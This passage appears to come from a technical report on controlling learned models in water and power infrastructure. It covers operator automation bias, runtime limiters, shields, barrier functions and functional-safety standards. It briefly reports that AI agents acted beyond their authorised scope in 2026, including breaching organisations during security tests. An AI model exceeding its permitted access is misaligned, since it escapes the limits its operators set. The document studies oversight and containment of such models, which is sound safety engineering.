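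A second approver is not an obvious remedy. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make both omission and commission errors. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. They linked complacency especially to situations in which other tasks compete for attention, as they do in a control room during a storm.

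Similar errors occur with newer AI advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) found that wrong AI suggestions reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience. The size of the effect on grid or water operators is uncertain because they may have a second gauge to check, which a radiologist reading a mammogram does not.

People can follow bad advice for different reasons. Some don't look at the other evidence, some look at it but discount it, and some look at it without taking it in. Putting a second gauge on the screen helps the first group but may do little for the other two.

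### How many errors get through

Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and the operator catches 70% of the dangerous ones. These are invented numbers, but they show how the quantities combine. If N is the number of recommendations per shift, p the share that are dangerous and c the share of those that the operator catches, the number that get through per shift is

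N × p × (1 − c) = 100 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.03

Operators approve one dangerous action about every 33 shifts, or about every 17 days in a control room with two shifts a day. An operator has 7.2 minutes for each recommendation if they have no other work.

If operators caught only 35% of dangerous recommendations, roughly the share of wrong instructions that the students caught, one would get through every 15 shifts. If they caught 90%, the interval would be 100 shifts, or only 50 days. Improving the model would help more. If one recommendation in 10,000 were dangerous and operators caught 70% of them, the interval would be 333 shifts. But operators who almost never see an error may check less carefully, and if their catch rate fell to 35%, the interval would be about 154 shifts.

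The averages also don't reflect the worst hours. A burst main or a storm can make the model more likely to err and produce many recommendations at once. If 40 of the day's 100 recommendations arrive in one hour, the operator has 90 seconds for each.

### Green's objection

Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies can legitimise flawed tools. An agency that would never let an unreliable algorithm decide alone may adopt it because a person will be checking its decisions.

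His subject was government decisions about people, and human approval is easier to do well in infrastructure. An operator finds out quickly and clearly when a tank overflows, whereas an official who wrongly denies someone a benefit may never find out. Engineers can also rehearse rare failures in a simulator. But the argument about adoption applies almost unchanged. "The operator will catch it" is a tempting answer to any awkward question about a model's error rate, but most companies will not have measured how often the operator does.

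One remedy is to have the operator enter an answer before seeing the model's recommendation. For example, the operator enters 4.1 metres, the screen then shows the model's 4.6, and a difference of more than, say, 0.3 metres triggers a second look. This stops the recommendation from anchoring the operator's judgement, and it preserves skill because the operator still does the work. It is slow, however, and a company could hardly require it for all 100 recommendations, so it makes most sense for those with serious consequences.

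Another is to seed the stream with deliberate errors, which the software blocks from reaching the equipment if the operator accepts them. Experiencing a failure seems to affect people's checking more than a long run of good advice does, so the seeded errors may improve vigilance as well as measure it. Measuring it precisely takes many of them. If an operator catches 14 out of 20, the measured rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. With 140 out of 200, the interval narrows to roughly 63% to 76%. A cautious company with only the 20 results would plan on 46%, which in the earlier example means a dangerous action gets through about every 19 shifts instead of every 33. Even 46% may be too high if the seeded errors are more obvious than real ones.

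Limiting workload may be the most useful response. Cutting the number of approvals from 100 a shift to 10 raises the time available for each from about 7 minutes to 72. The company then has to decide whether to drop the other 90 or let the model make small changes without approval, which moves those changes into closed-loop control. Requiring approval only for the few actions that could do real damage may therefore protect a plant better than requiring it for every action.

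These measures address Green's doubts about human performance better than his doubts about legitimacy. He proposed that an agency should have to show evidence in advance that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works. A simple version for an operating company would be to ask whether it would still accept the model if the operator caught none of its errors. If not, the company is relying on the operator to catch errors and needs to measure what share of them the operator catches.

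### When the process is faster than a person

Human approval of each action is possible only when someone has time to give it. Protective relays typically detect a short circuit on a transmission line and open the breakers in around a tenth of a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button in response to an expected signal, without reading or judging anything.

Slower disturbances can also develop too quickly for control-room operators to respond. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert about computational loads, mainly data centres, that required grid companies to take seven actions. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) reports that NERC had seen large customers cut their consumption abruptly, and power oscillations develop, within seconds, which left "little or no room for real-time responses". Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals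 Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026) reports the same concern in a voluntary guideline that NERC addressed to data-centre developers and equipment makers as well as grid companies. The limit described in the alert and guideline applies to any scheme in which a person must act first, although neither document is about learned models in control.

Suppose a power swing doubles in size every three seconds, and an operator takes 30 seconds to read and approve a recommendation. By then the swing would have doubled ten times, to about 1,000 times its original size, unless protective equipment had already disconnected something. The model would also have calculated its recommendation for grid conditions that had since changed. Carrying it out late could do harm even if it was correct when it appeared, so recommendations about fast processes need an expiry time.

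Engineers solved this problem for conventional protection by approving the settings in advance. Someone approves the current at which a relay will open its breaker, perhaps years before it does, and no one has to approve each opening. Advance approval is harder for a learned model because an engineer cannot predict what it will do from a short list of settings. The approver has to rely on tests and on limits that hold whatever the model commands.

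For processes that unfold over minutes or hours, a company might replace approval with a veto, so that the model announces each change and makes it unless the operator objects within ten minutes. This saves effort when the model is usually right and delay is harmful, but changes the operator never sees now go ahead. If the operator misses 20% of the announcements and catches 70% of the dangerous changes among the rest, the share of dangerous changes that go ahead rises from 30% to 44%. In the earlier example, that is one dangerous change about every 23 shifts.

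A veto also leaves a poorer record, because silence may mean that the operator checked the change and agreed, or that the operator never saw it. It does little to preserve skill, since the operator can go for weeks without making a decision. A veto is easiest to defend where a mistake takes effect slowly and can be reversed, as with a modest change to the tank's set point, and where the announcement reliably reaches someone.

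When a process is fast, the operator can switch the model off but can't veto individual commands. If the model sends a command every second and the operator takes 30 seconds to notice a problem and switch it off, about 30 commands will already have reached the equipment. The plant therefore has to withstand the worst 30 commands the model could send.

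## Limits enforced outside the model

Engineers can put a limiter between the model and the actuators, a separate device or program that passes only commands that keep the plant within set limits. They approve the limits in advance, as they do a relay's settings, and the model controls the equipment within them. A plant that has to withstand the worst 30 commands a model could send is easier to design if the limiter blocks some of them.

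A limiter outside the model can be simple even when the model isn't, which is its main advantage. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a limiter does not become harder to verify as the controller behind it grows more complex. Like a separate trip, the limiter does not need re-examining every time engineers change the controller. They still have to test the changed controller, since Hobbs and colleagues present run time assurance as a way to increase confidence in a system, not as a substitute for having any confidence in the controller.

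### Permissions, clamps and rate limits

The simplest limit is a list of what the model may write to. The PLC, or a gateway in front of it, rejects every other command. For the hill tank, the list might look like this:

| Item | Model's access | Limits on what it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Level, flow and pump readings | Read only | Not applicable |
| Level set point | Read and write | 3.5 to 4.5 m, changing by at most 0.1 m every ten minutes |
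| Pump speed, controller constants A and B | Read only | Not applicable |
| High-level switch at 4.8 m | None | Not applicable |
| The permission list itself | None | Not applicable |

A language model may not follow an instruction to change only the level set point, so such an instruction cannot replace this list. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted beyond their authorised scope, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Permissions therefore must not depend on the model's compliance, and the model's account must not be able to change them.

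A clamp handles values outside the allowed range:

permitted value = max(lowest, min(highest, requested value))

A rate limit uses the same formula, but its two bounds are the last value plus or minus the largest allowed step. Suppose the set point is 4.0 metres and the model outputs 4.8. The clamp reduces this to 4.5, and the rate limit reduces it to 4.1. If the model keeps outputting 4.8, the set point takes another 40 minutes to reach 4.5, so an operator who is watching has time to object. The rate limit slows corrections as well as mistakes, so the operator's entries should bypass it.

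A fixed range does not change with the state of the plant. A fully open inlet valve is harmless when the tank is a quarter full but dangerous when the tank is nearly full. A range narrow enough to be safe for a nearly full tank would make the model fill an empty one too slowly.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

A limiter that uses the state of the plant needs an alternative when it rejects the model's command, usually the fallback controller. This is the conventional or manual control that takes over when the model is removed. For the hill tank, the fallback controller is the fixed control law with the last approved set point.

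Closing a tank's inlet for an hour may do no harm, but switching off a grid would cause the blackout the limiter was meant to prevent. Infrastructure of this kind needs a fallback that keeps it running. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes that traffic signals fall back to fixed-time plans that include pedestrians in every phase. For power, it proposes dispatching by fixed rules that let the grid survive the loss of any one component, with rotating cuts that spare clinics and lifts.

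The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, combines a model, a fallback controller and a rule for switching between them. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, summarised it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts a list, and a small checker confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. A plant is harder to protect this way because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution was to allow a command only if the plant would still be recoverable after carrying it out. He cited the Boeing 777, whose elaborate normal controller should keep the aircraft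 within the range that a simpler second controller can handle. The second controller uses control laws developed for the 747, which by then had been in use for over 25 years.

To define "recoverable", let A be the set of admissible states, those that satisfy every safety constraint. Let φ(t; x) be the state that the plant reaches after time t if the fallback controller takes over in state x. The recoverable set is

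R = { x ∈ A : φ(t; x) ∈ A for all t ≥ 0 }

A state can be admissible without being recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time.

Before each command takes effect, the limiter predicts what would happen if the plant followed the model for one control interval and the fallback controller from then on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes this check. If the predicted state at the end of that interval is recoverable (in R), the limiter passes the command. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over. A plant that starts in R stays there as long as the predictions are right, because every accepted command leads to a state in R and the fallback controller keeps the plant there.

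Sha wanted the fallback controller to be simple enough to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace that verification. In the version Hobbs and colleagues describe, the fallback controller proposes a complete recovery plan and the limiter simulates it. If the plan fails the test, the plant follows the last plan that passed. This allows better fallback controllers, but it makes the plant's safety depend even more on the accuracy of the simulation.

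### Calculating when to take over

The level in the hill tank rises by at most 0.2 metres an hour, so a limiter has plenty of time to act. A small tank in a chemical plant can fill much faster. Suppose it has an area of 10 m² and overflows at 5 metres, the worst inflow is 0.5 m³/s, and the inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close. At full inflow the level rises by 0.5 / 10 = 0.05 metres a second, so it can rise by 1 metre while the valve closes. The limiter must therefore command the valve to close when the level reaches 4 metres.

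If the limiter reads the level once a second, the water can rise another 0.05 metres before the next reading. In general, with overflow height H, inflow Q and area S,

override level = H − (Q / S) × (closing time + scan time) = 5 − 0.05 × 21 = 3.95 m

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same adjustment in general terms. The designer shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of a time step. At 3.95 metres the operator's screen still shows more than a metre of empty tank, so the takeover may look like a false alarm to someone who hasn't seen the calculation.

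The calculation assumes that nothing drains from the tank and that the valve passes its full flow until it shuts. If the flow fell steadily as the valve closed, the level would rise by only half a metre and the limiter could wait until 4.45 metres. That would give the model useful room to operate, but the company would first have to measure how the valve behaves. Other errors could make the tank overflow. If a new upstream pump raises the worst inflow to 0.6 m³/s, the level could rise by 1.26 metres after passing 3.95 metres. A worn valve that takes 26 seconds to close would allow a rise of 1.35 metres. The company therefore has to time the valve regularly and recalculate the override level whenever the pipework changes.

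A single override level is also stricter than it needs to be. A valve that is only a quarter open might close in 5 seconds, and the tank would then still be recoverable at 4.7 metres, even with the one-second scan. A limiter could calculate the recoverable level at every scan, but this would require more computing and a program that is more complicated to verify. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds a similar trade-off among published Simplex designs. Calculating the reachable states during operation reduces unnecessary takeovers but takes computing time, while sets of states fixed in advance suit modest hardware but restrict performance more.

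Engineers can also test such a calculation on physical equipment. *Unified Energy Function Tailored to Inverter-Based Resources with PI Controllers* (2026) did this for an inverter, the device that connects solar panels or batteries to the grid. According to the calculation, the inverter would recover from voltage dips of up to 18.2 milliseconds. With a physical controller connected to a simulated grid, the measured limit was 19.7 milliseconds, and a dip of 19.8 milliseconds made the inverter unstable. The calculated limit was about 8% shorter than the measured one, so the error was on the safe side. The test involved one inverter and no learned model, so it supports calculating recovery limits in advance but doesn't test a complete Simplex system.

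### Shields and barrier functions

A Simplex limiter replaces the model completely when it intervenes. Engineers have also developed limiters that remove or adjust only the unsafe commands.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, start from written safety rules, such as a minimum level for a water tank or a requirement that an opened valve stay open for at least three seconds. They add a coarse description of how the plant can respond to each action. Software then treats control as a game against the plant and finds W, the set of states from which the controller can always obey the rules, whatever the plant does next. The resulting shield allows an action only if

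x′ ∈ W for every next state x′ that could follow the action

For the chemical tank, with level h, keeping the valve open for another second is allowed only if

h + 0.05 × (1 + 20) ≤ 5

This again gives 3.95 metres. The shield can give the model a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the model's choice and replace it if it is unsafe.

A limiter that checks only whether the next state is safe can allow an action that makes a later overflow unavoidable. At 4.94 metres, it would allow the valve to stay open, because the level one second later would be 4.99 metres. After that, no command could prevent an overflow if the inflow stayed at its worst. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) describes a similar problem in a method for water systems, where forcing each of a model's actions into the set that is safe at that moment can leave no safe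 action later.

A control barrier function limits how quickly the plant may approach a boundary. Engineers choose a function b that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, then require

db/dt ≥ −γb

where γ is a positive constant. The limiter, often called a filter, sends the command closest to the model's request that satisfies the inequality. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed this use of barrier functions, which had previously served to verify controllers but not to design them.

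For the tank, let b = 5 − h and let the command be the inflow q. The level rises at q / 10, so db/dt = −q / 10. With γ = 0.05 per second, the inequality becomes

q ≤ 0.5 × (5 − h)

The model may use the full inflow of 0.5 m³/s until the water is 4 metres deep, but only 0.25 m³/s at 4.5 metres and 0.05 m³/s at 4.9 metres. The inflow tapers off instead of stopping abruptly, and in theory the water never reaches the rim.

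The actual flow has to follow the formula, which at 4 metres means falling by 0.025 m³/s every second. A valve that takes 20 seconds to close can just achieve this if its flow falls in proportion to its movement. If the valve passes full flow until it is almost shut, the water reaches the rim as the valve closes, and a one-second delay causes an overflow.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, a barrier filter works only if obeying the inequality keeps the plant in the safe set and every safe state offers at least one command that obeys it. Engineers establish both conditions from a model of the plant. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) showed that, under outside disturbances, the guarantee applies only to a relaxed version of the safe set. A company that needs to keep the water below 5 metres should therefore set the barrier's limit lower than that.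 *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) found that the filter can also create unwanted states in which the plant settles and stays.

Shields depend on knowledge of the plant too. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing shields typically assume known plant behaviour, a requirement "seldom met in practice". Its shield uses a range of possible behaviours estimated from samples and guarantees safety with a chosen probability under the worst behaviour in that range. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) addresses the same problem for barrier filters by fitting the plant model to data. Its filter had no violations in tests of balancing a pole on a cart. However, a plant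 model fitted to data is itself a learned model, so a company that put one in its limiter would lose part of the advantage of a limiter that engineers can check.

### Harm inside the limits

A limiter does not stop a bad command that is within the limits. For example, the hill tank's model could set the level to 3.5 metres the day before a heatwave and leave the town short of water the next evening. The basic remedy is to choose a range in which the company could tolerate any value, even if this gives up some of the savings expected from the model.

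Another remedy is to hand control to a conventional optimisation program when conditions are unfamiliar. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) proposes this for local electricity networks. The method separates ordinary randomness, such as passing clouds, from uncertainty caused by conditions unlike the training data, and hands over control when the second kind passes a threshold. This might catch situations that no fixed limit covers. But the uncertainty estimate comes from a learned network trained with the controller, so both could be wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions. The method could reasonably supplement a fixed limiter, but not replace one.

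When a shield rejects a model's command, the command it substitutes matters as much as the decision to reject. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a shield on a small simulated grid after forcing a line out of service. Each run lasted up to 200 steps. A line loading of 1 is the thermal limit.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Average commands rejected |
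|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned model with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned model with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield helped the grid survive about three times as long, but the average peak was still above the limit. One likely reason is that the shield replaced rejected commands with no action, which does not relieve an overload that the outage has already caused. On a larger grid, the unshielded model survived all 200 steps with an average peak of 0.88, while the two-level model with a safety filter reached 0.87, so the filter added little. These results deserve caution because Malik's preprint is inconsistent about how the shield replaces commands and still contains a drafting note about missing figures. They do, however, contradict Malik's description of safety as a hard guarantee that holds regardless of the learned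 policy's quality.

Some harm builds up from commands that are individually harmless. A model might save money by starting and stopping a pump a dozen times a night, which wears out the motor, or by leaving water in a tank until its disinfectant decays. Engineers can set cumulative limits, such as a maximum number of pump starts per day or a maximum time between complete changes of the tank's water. The water-systems method described above suggests a broader test, because it defines safety relative to a trusted controller. Roughly, the model's losses may exceed that controller's by no more than a chosen fraction. If the fraction is 10%, the model's losses could total at most 110 units by the time the trusted controller's would have reached 100. This test covers only the harms that are counted as losses, so the company still needs to inspect the equipment.

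### When the model and the limiter share a sensor

If the chemical tank's gauge sticks at 3.8 metres, a limiter that uses the same gauge will never act, because the reading stays below the 3.95 metres that would trigger it. Verifying the limiter's program will not reveal this. The limiter needs its own gauge, preferably of a different type, so that the same dirt or calibration mistake is less likely to affect both.

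The limiter can also compare sensors with one another. If the flow meter shows 0.3 m³/s entering the tank and nothing is leaving, the level should rise by 30 centimetres in ten seconds. A level gauge that doesn't move in that time is probably faulty. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate failure monitor to look for failed or outdated signals, so that the limiter does not act on false information.

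The right response to a failed sensor depends on the equipment. Hobbs and colleagues describe the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which in 2016 pulled a jet out of a dive after its student pilot passed out in a tight turn. The system must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a manoeuvre based on false information could fly the aircraft into the ground. For the chemical tank, if the sensor gives no reading, closing the inlet is safer, provided the process downstream can manage without the supply. Even with these checks, a limiter that shares a sensor with the model deserves little credit as an independent layer in the company's risk assessment.

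### Repeated switching and neighbouring controllers

A limiter can wear out the equipment it protects. Suppose it returns control to the model as soon as the level in the chemical tank falls below 3.95 metres. The model opens the valve, the level rises above 3.95 metres again within seconds, and the limiter closes the valve. If the valve reverses every ten seconds, it does so 8,640 times a day.

The usual fix is a latch, which keeps the fallback controller in charge until the plant meets a separate release condition. If the model regains control only below 3.5 metres, and the process draws 0.02 m³/s, the level takes at least 225 seconds to fall that far from 3.95 metres. The company can also keep the model off if the fallback takes over several times in an hour. That limit should be set in its operating procedures. A barrier filter avoids abrupt switching but needs more computation.

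Frequent takeovers also annoy people. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its designers therefore had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt they needed to, then used the results to decide how late the system should act. To judge whether its limiter's margins are too wide, a company could run the limiter in shadow mode for a few months and count how often it would have intervened.

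If an actuator has deteriorated, the limits may have to change. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) proposes that an operator adjust a setting that balances an inverter's immediate performance against its readiness for later events. A plant manager makes a similar choice when accepting slower filling to spare a worn valve until the next maintenance shutdown. The evidence for the proposal comes from simulation.

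Limiters can also work against each other. Suppose two tanks share a supply, and closing the first tank's inlet diverts 0.3 m³/s to the second. This raises the second tank's worst-case inflow to 0.8 m³/s, so its limiter should act at 3.32 metres instead of 3.95. At the old setting, the second tank could overflow even with both limiters working as designed. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same problem in aircraft, where avoiding the ground may mean crossing into forbidden airspace. A single system that accounts for all the limits can find a better response, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate limiters are easier to verify, but engineers have to decide which one takes priority.

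Engineers can look for such conflicts by connecting the physical controllers to a simulated plant before installing them. *Consideration of Control-Loop Interaction in Transient Stability of Grid-Following Inverters* (2026) used this method to study interacting control loops inside an inverter during voltage dips, sudden phase changes and variations in input power. Recent results for process plants are harder to find. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a standard benchmark of four connected tanks whose levels interact, but a working chemical plant has aging valves and may have hundreds of control loops.

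## Learned models in safety functions

A switch backs up the hill tank's model and limiter by cutting power to the pump at 4.8 metres. The switch performs a safety function, as does a relay that opens a breaker when a tree falls on a power line. A learned model could take over either job, but it would then be the protection itself, perhaps with nothing simpler to catch its mistakes. It would therefore need much stronger evidence than a model that only chooses set points.

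### How rarely protection may fail

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical limits on dangerous failures for each of the four safety integrity levels (SILs). For the tank, a dangerous failure means that the pump keeps running after the water reaches 4.8 metres. If a plant needs the safety function no more than once a year, the standard limits the average probability that the function fails when needed. Otherwise, it limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

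| SIL | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pump would overfill the tank once in ten years without the switch, and the switch fails on one demand in 200, which is in the SIL 2 band. The expected frequency of overflows is

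demand rate × probability of failure on demand = 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year

or one in 2,000 years. If a learned controller makes mistakes that call on the switch once a year, the figure becomes one in 200 years, although nobody has touched the switch. A model can therefore weaken protection without being part of it.

Electronic components fail at random, and engineers can estimate how often from failure records. Software faults are systematic, meaning they remain until someone changes the design. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, states that engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it lets a company claim the target figure for a safety function if the company has met all of the standard's requirements. A SIL claim for software therefore depends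 on how engineers specified, wrote, reviewed and tested the program. If those methods don't work on a learned model, the company has little support for its claim.

### Why the usual methods fit badly

The tank's switch must stop the pump when the level reaches 4.8 metres. If a PLC did this, an engineer could trace the requirement to a line of its program and test that line at 4.79 and 4.80 metres, but a learned model has no such line. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on the use of AI in safety functions, explains that the choice of training data takes the place of a specification, so a tester has no individual statements to check the behaviour against. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report's text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

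A company could also write the one-sentence requirement for a model, but it would hardly need a model for such a simple hazard. Learned protection is more attractive for a requirement such as "trip when a live conductor has fallen on dry ground", because nobody can list every signal the fault might produce.

Another difficulty is that code coverage is less informative for neural networks than for ordinary software. Testers of ordinary software measure what share of a program's statements and branches their tests have run, because an untested branch may contain a fault. A typical neural network does the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can run nearly all of its code without showing how the network handles other inputs.

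The failure probability also depends on what the model encounters. If a share wᵢ of real faults is of type i, and the model misses a share mᵢ of that type, then

probability of failure on demand = Σ wᵢ × mᵢ

Suppose a model on a power line misses 0.1% of ordinary faults and 20% of an unusual type. If the unusual type makes up 1% of faults, the model misses 0.3% overall, which is in the SIL 2 band. Then solar farms connect nearby. Their inverters feed much less current into a fault than conventional generators do, and the unusual type rises to 10% of faults. The model now misses 2.1%, which is in the SIL 1 band, although its software has not changed. The same change can also affect a conventional relay, but an engineer can recalculate which faults it will miss.

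Retraining could correct this but, as with the tank's set-point model, it can also change behaviour that engineers have already tested. That conflicts with normal safety practice, which TR 5469 describes as giving each hazard its own safeguards and verifying each safeguard separately.

### How TR 5469 sorts the cases

TR 5469 offers an example of a classification that crosses how a plant uses AI with how far engineers can assure it. The usage levels run from A to D:

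| Usage level | Role of the AI | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can decide automatically | The model stops the pump |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot decide automatically | The model checks the switch for faults |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | The model drafts the trip program |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that cannot | The model drafts a program that reports faults |
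| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | The model chooses set points and so changes how often the switch has to act |
| D | Outside, with enough separation to have no effect | The model forecasts bills on an isolated computer |

The other axis has three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, they cannot identify such methods. One product can contain all three classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

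At level D, existing standards are sufficient for every class. From A1 to C, class II technology needs extra requirements, and the report identifies no suitable set of properties and methods for class III. This restriction applies even to a class III model that only chooses set points, if its mistakes can trigger the trip more often. A company therefore has good reason to move such a model to level D by using a separate trip and tight limits enforced outside the model. The classification also permits continued learning during operation only at level D.

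The scheme is more useful for spotting a bad argument than for deciding a close case. Whether a network is class II or III depends on whether someone can name methods that reduce the risk enough, and the company selling the network may be more easily satisfied than the assessor. The usage level can also change while the software stays the same, for example if a company stops testing the tank's switch manually because a model checks it.

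### The next edition of IEC 61508

The February 2025 draft adds these classes to IEC 61508. Its scope includes class I software, and class II software if the developer also meets the requirements of the new ISO/IEC TS 22440. It provides no such route for class III software. According to a note, SILs can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A buyer should therefore read "runs on SIL 3 hardware" as describing the computer, not the model.

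TS 22440 is the planned successor to TR 5469. The AI and functional-safety committees are writing it together, according to BSI, the British standards body. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, describes part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, part 2 as guidance and part 3 as examples. The series covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The move from a report to requirements matters because TR 5469 gives assessors a vocabulary but no requirements that a developer could breach.

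None of this was settled by mid-2026. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of part 3 on 11 April. The hardware part of the new IEC 61508 reached the final approval stage on 29 May, and the software part on 1 June. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, but its timetable may be out of date, because it still lists the 2025 vote draft as due in early 2026. Until the new edition appears, companies have the 2010 edition, which *AI at work* (2021) described as taking no account of AI.

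### Keeping learned models out

The simplest policy is to exclude learned models from safety functions. TR 5469 notes that some standards already forbid AI there. *AI at work* recounts that a 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI pointed to conventional protection for safety-critical functions. The report's example was a light barrier, which stops a machine when someone reaches through a beam. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise against letting language models make safety decisions in OT.

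This policy is plainly right for the hill tank. A switch measures the hazard directly and costs little, and a technician can test it by lifting the float. A model would offer almost no benefit and would add new ways to fail, including failing in the same unfamiliar conditions as a learned set-point controller.

Excluding learned models from safety functions is harder to defend where no simple device can detect the hazard. A live conductor lying on dry ground can start a fire or kill someone, yet it may draw so little current that an ordinary relay cannot distinguish it from household demand. A company that refuses on principle to use a learned detector for such faults still faces the risk it already had.

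### Models that may trip but never block a trip

Many engineers would accept a compromise in which the model can add a trip but cannot prevent one:

trip = conventional device OR learned model

The advantage is that the company needs to prove very little about the model's ability to detect faults. Suppose the conventional device misses one fault in 1,000 and the model misses one in 20. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault only once in 20,000 faults. Even if the model misses every fault that the conventional device misses, the pair misses one in 1,000, the same as the conventional device alone.

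The result is very different if the model has to agree before the plant trips:

trip = conventional device AND learned model

If a learned model misses about one fault in 20 and can block a conventional relay's trips, the pair will also miss about one in 20, because the model blocks a correct trip each time it misses a fault. The arrangement has a reasonable purpose, since conventional relays sometimes trip healthy lines and a model might prevent this. But a model that can block trips can defeat the protection, so it would have to meet the same safety integrity level (SIL) as the relay it overrules.

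Trip-only use has two conditions that are easy to breach gradually. The model must not share an output, a power supply or a program with the conventional device in a way that could disable that device. The company must also claim no credit for the model in its SIL calculation. If managers later cite the model as a reason to test the conventional device less often, they have begun to rely on the model. TR 5469 makes a similar distinction by assigning level C to techniques that clearly add risk reduction and whose failure is not critical.

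An unneeded trip can be dangerous, however. A chemical plant may have to flare gas when it shuts down and then go through a risky restart, and a false trip on a power line can cut off a hospital. A false trip of the hill tank's pump does less harm than one in many other processes, because the town still has hours of water left and the operator can restart the pump. Trip-only use is therefore safest where the tripped state is safe and the plant can stay in it for a while.

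### Assuring the model itself

Where a missed trip and an unneeded one can both do serious harm, the OR arrangement isn't enough, and some engineers would rather develop new ways to assure the model. Carmakers have gone furthest, because no simple sensor can recognise a pedestrian. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) is a specification for safety and AI in vehicles, and BSI says the framework covers data quality, architecture, testing and the argument that ties the evidence together. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), from a Japanese project on the same problem, names an added safety monitor as a popular measure, so even this approach often keeps a conventional component alongside the model.

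For class II models, TR 5469 suggests that engineers list the dangerous situations and check that the data include each one. They then check that the test data cover the reasonable variations, that there are enough varied examples, and that the model's output stays stable when an input changes slightly. For a line relay, they might combine ten types of short circuit with 20 locations, ten values of fault resistance, 12 moments in the voltage cycle and five load levels. That makes 120,000 cases, which a simulator can produce.

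Such a test is far more demanding than an average accuracy score, and it would expose a model that fails on one rare combination. However, it covers only the variations that someone thought of, and only as well as the simulator reproduces them. A larger problem is that even a company that completes every check may have no accepted way to show from the results that the model meets a SIL target, such as one dangerous failure in 1,000 demands. Companies that want to use learned models in safety functions should probably begin with functions that need no more than SIL 1. EU machinery and AI law may impose further duties on them.

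### Learned protection on power lines

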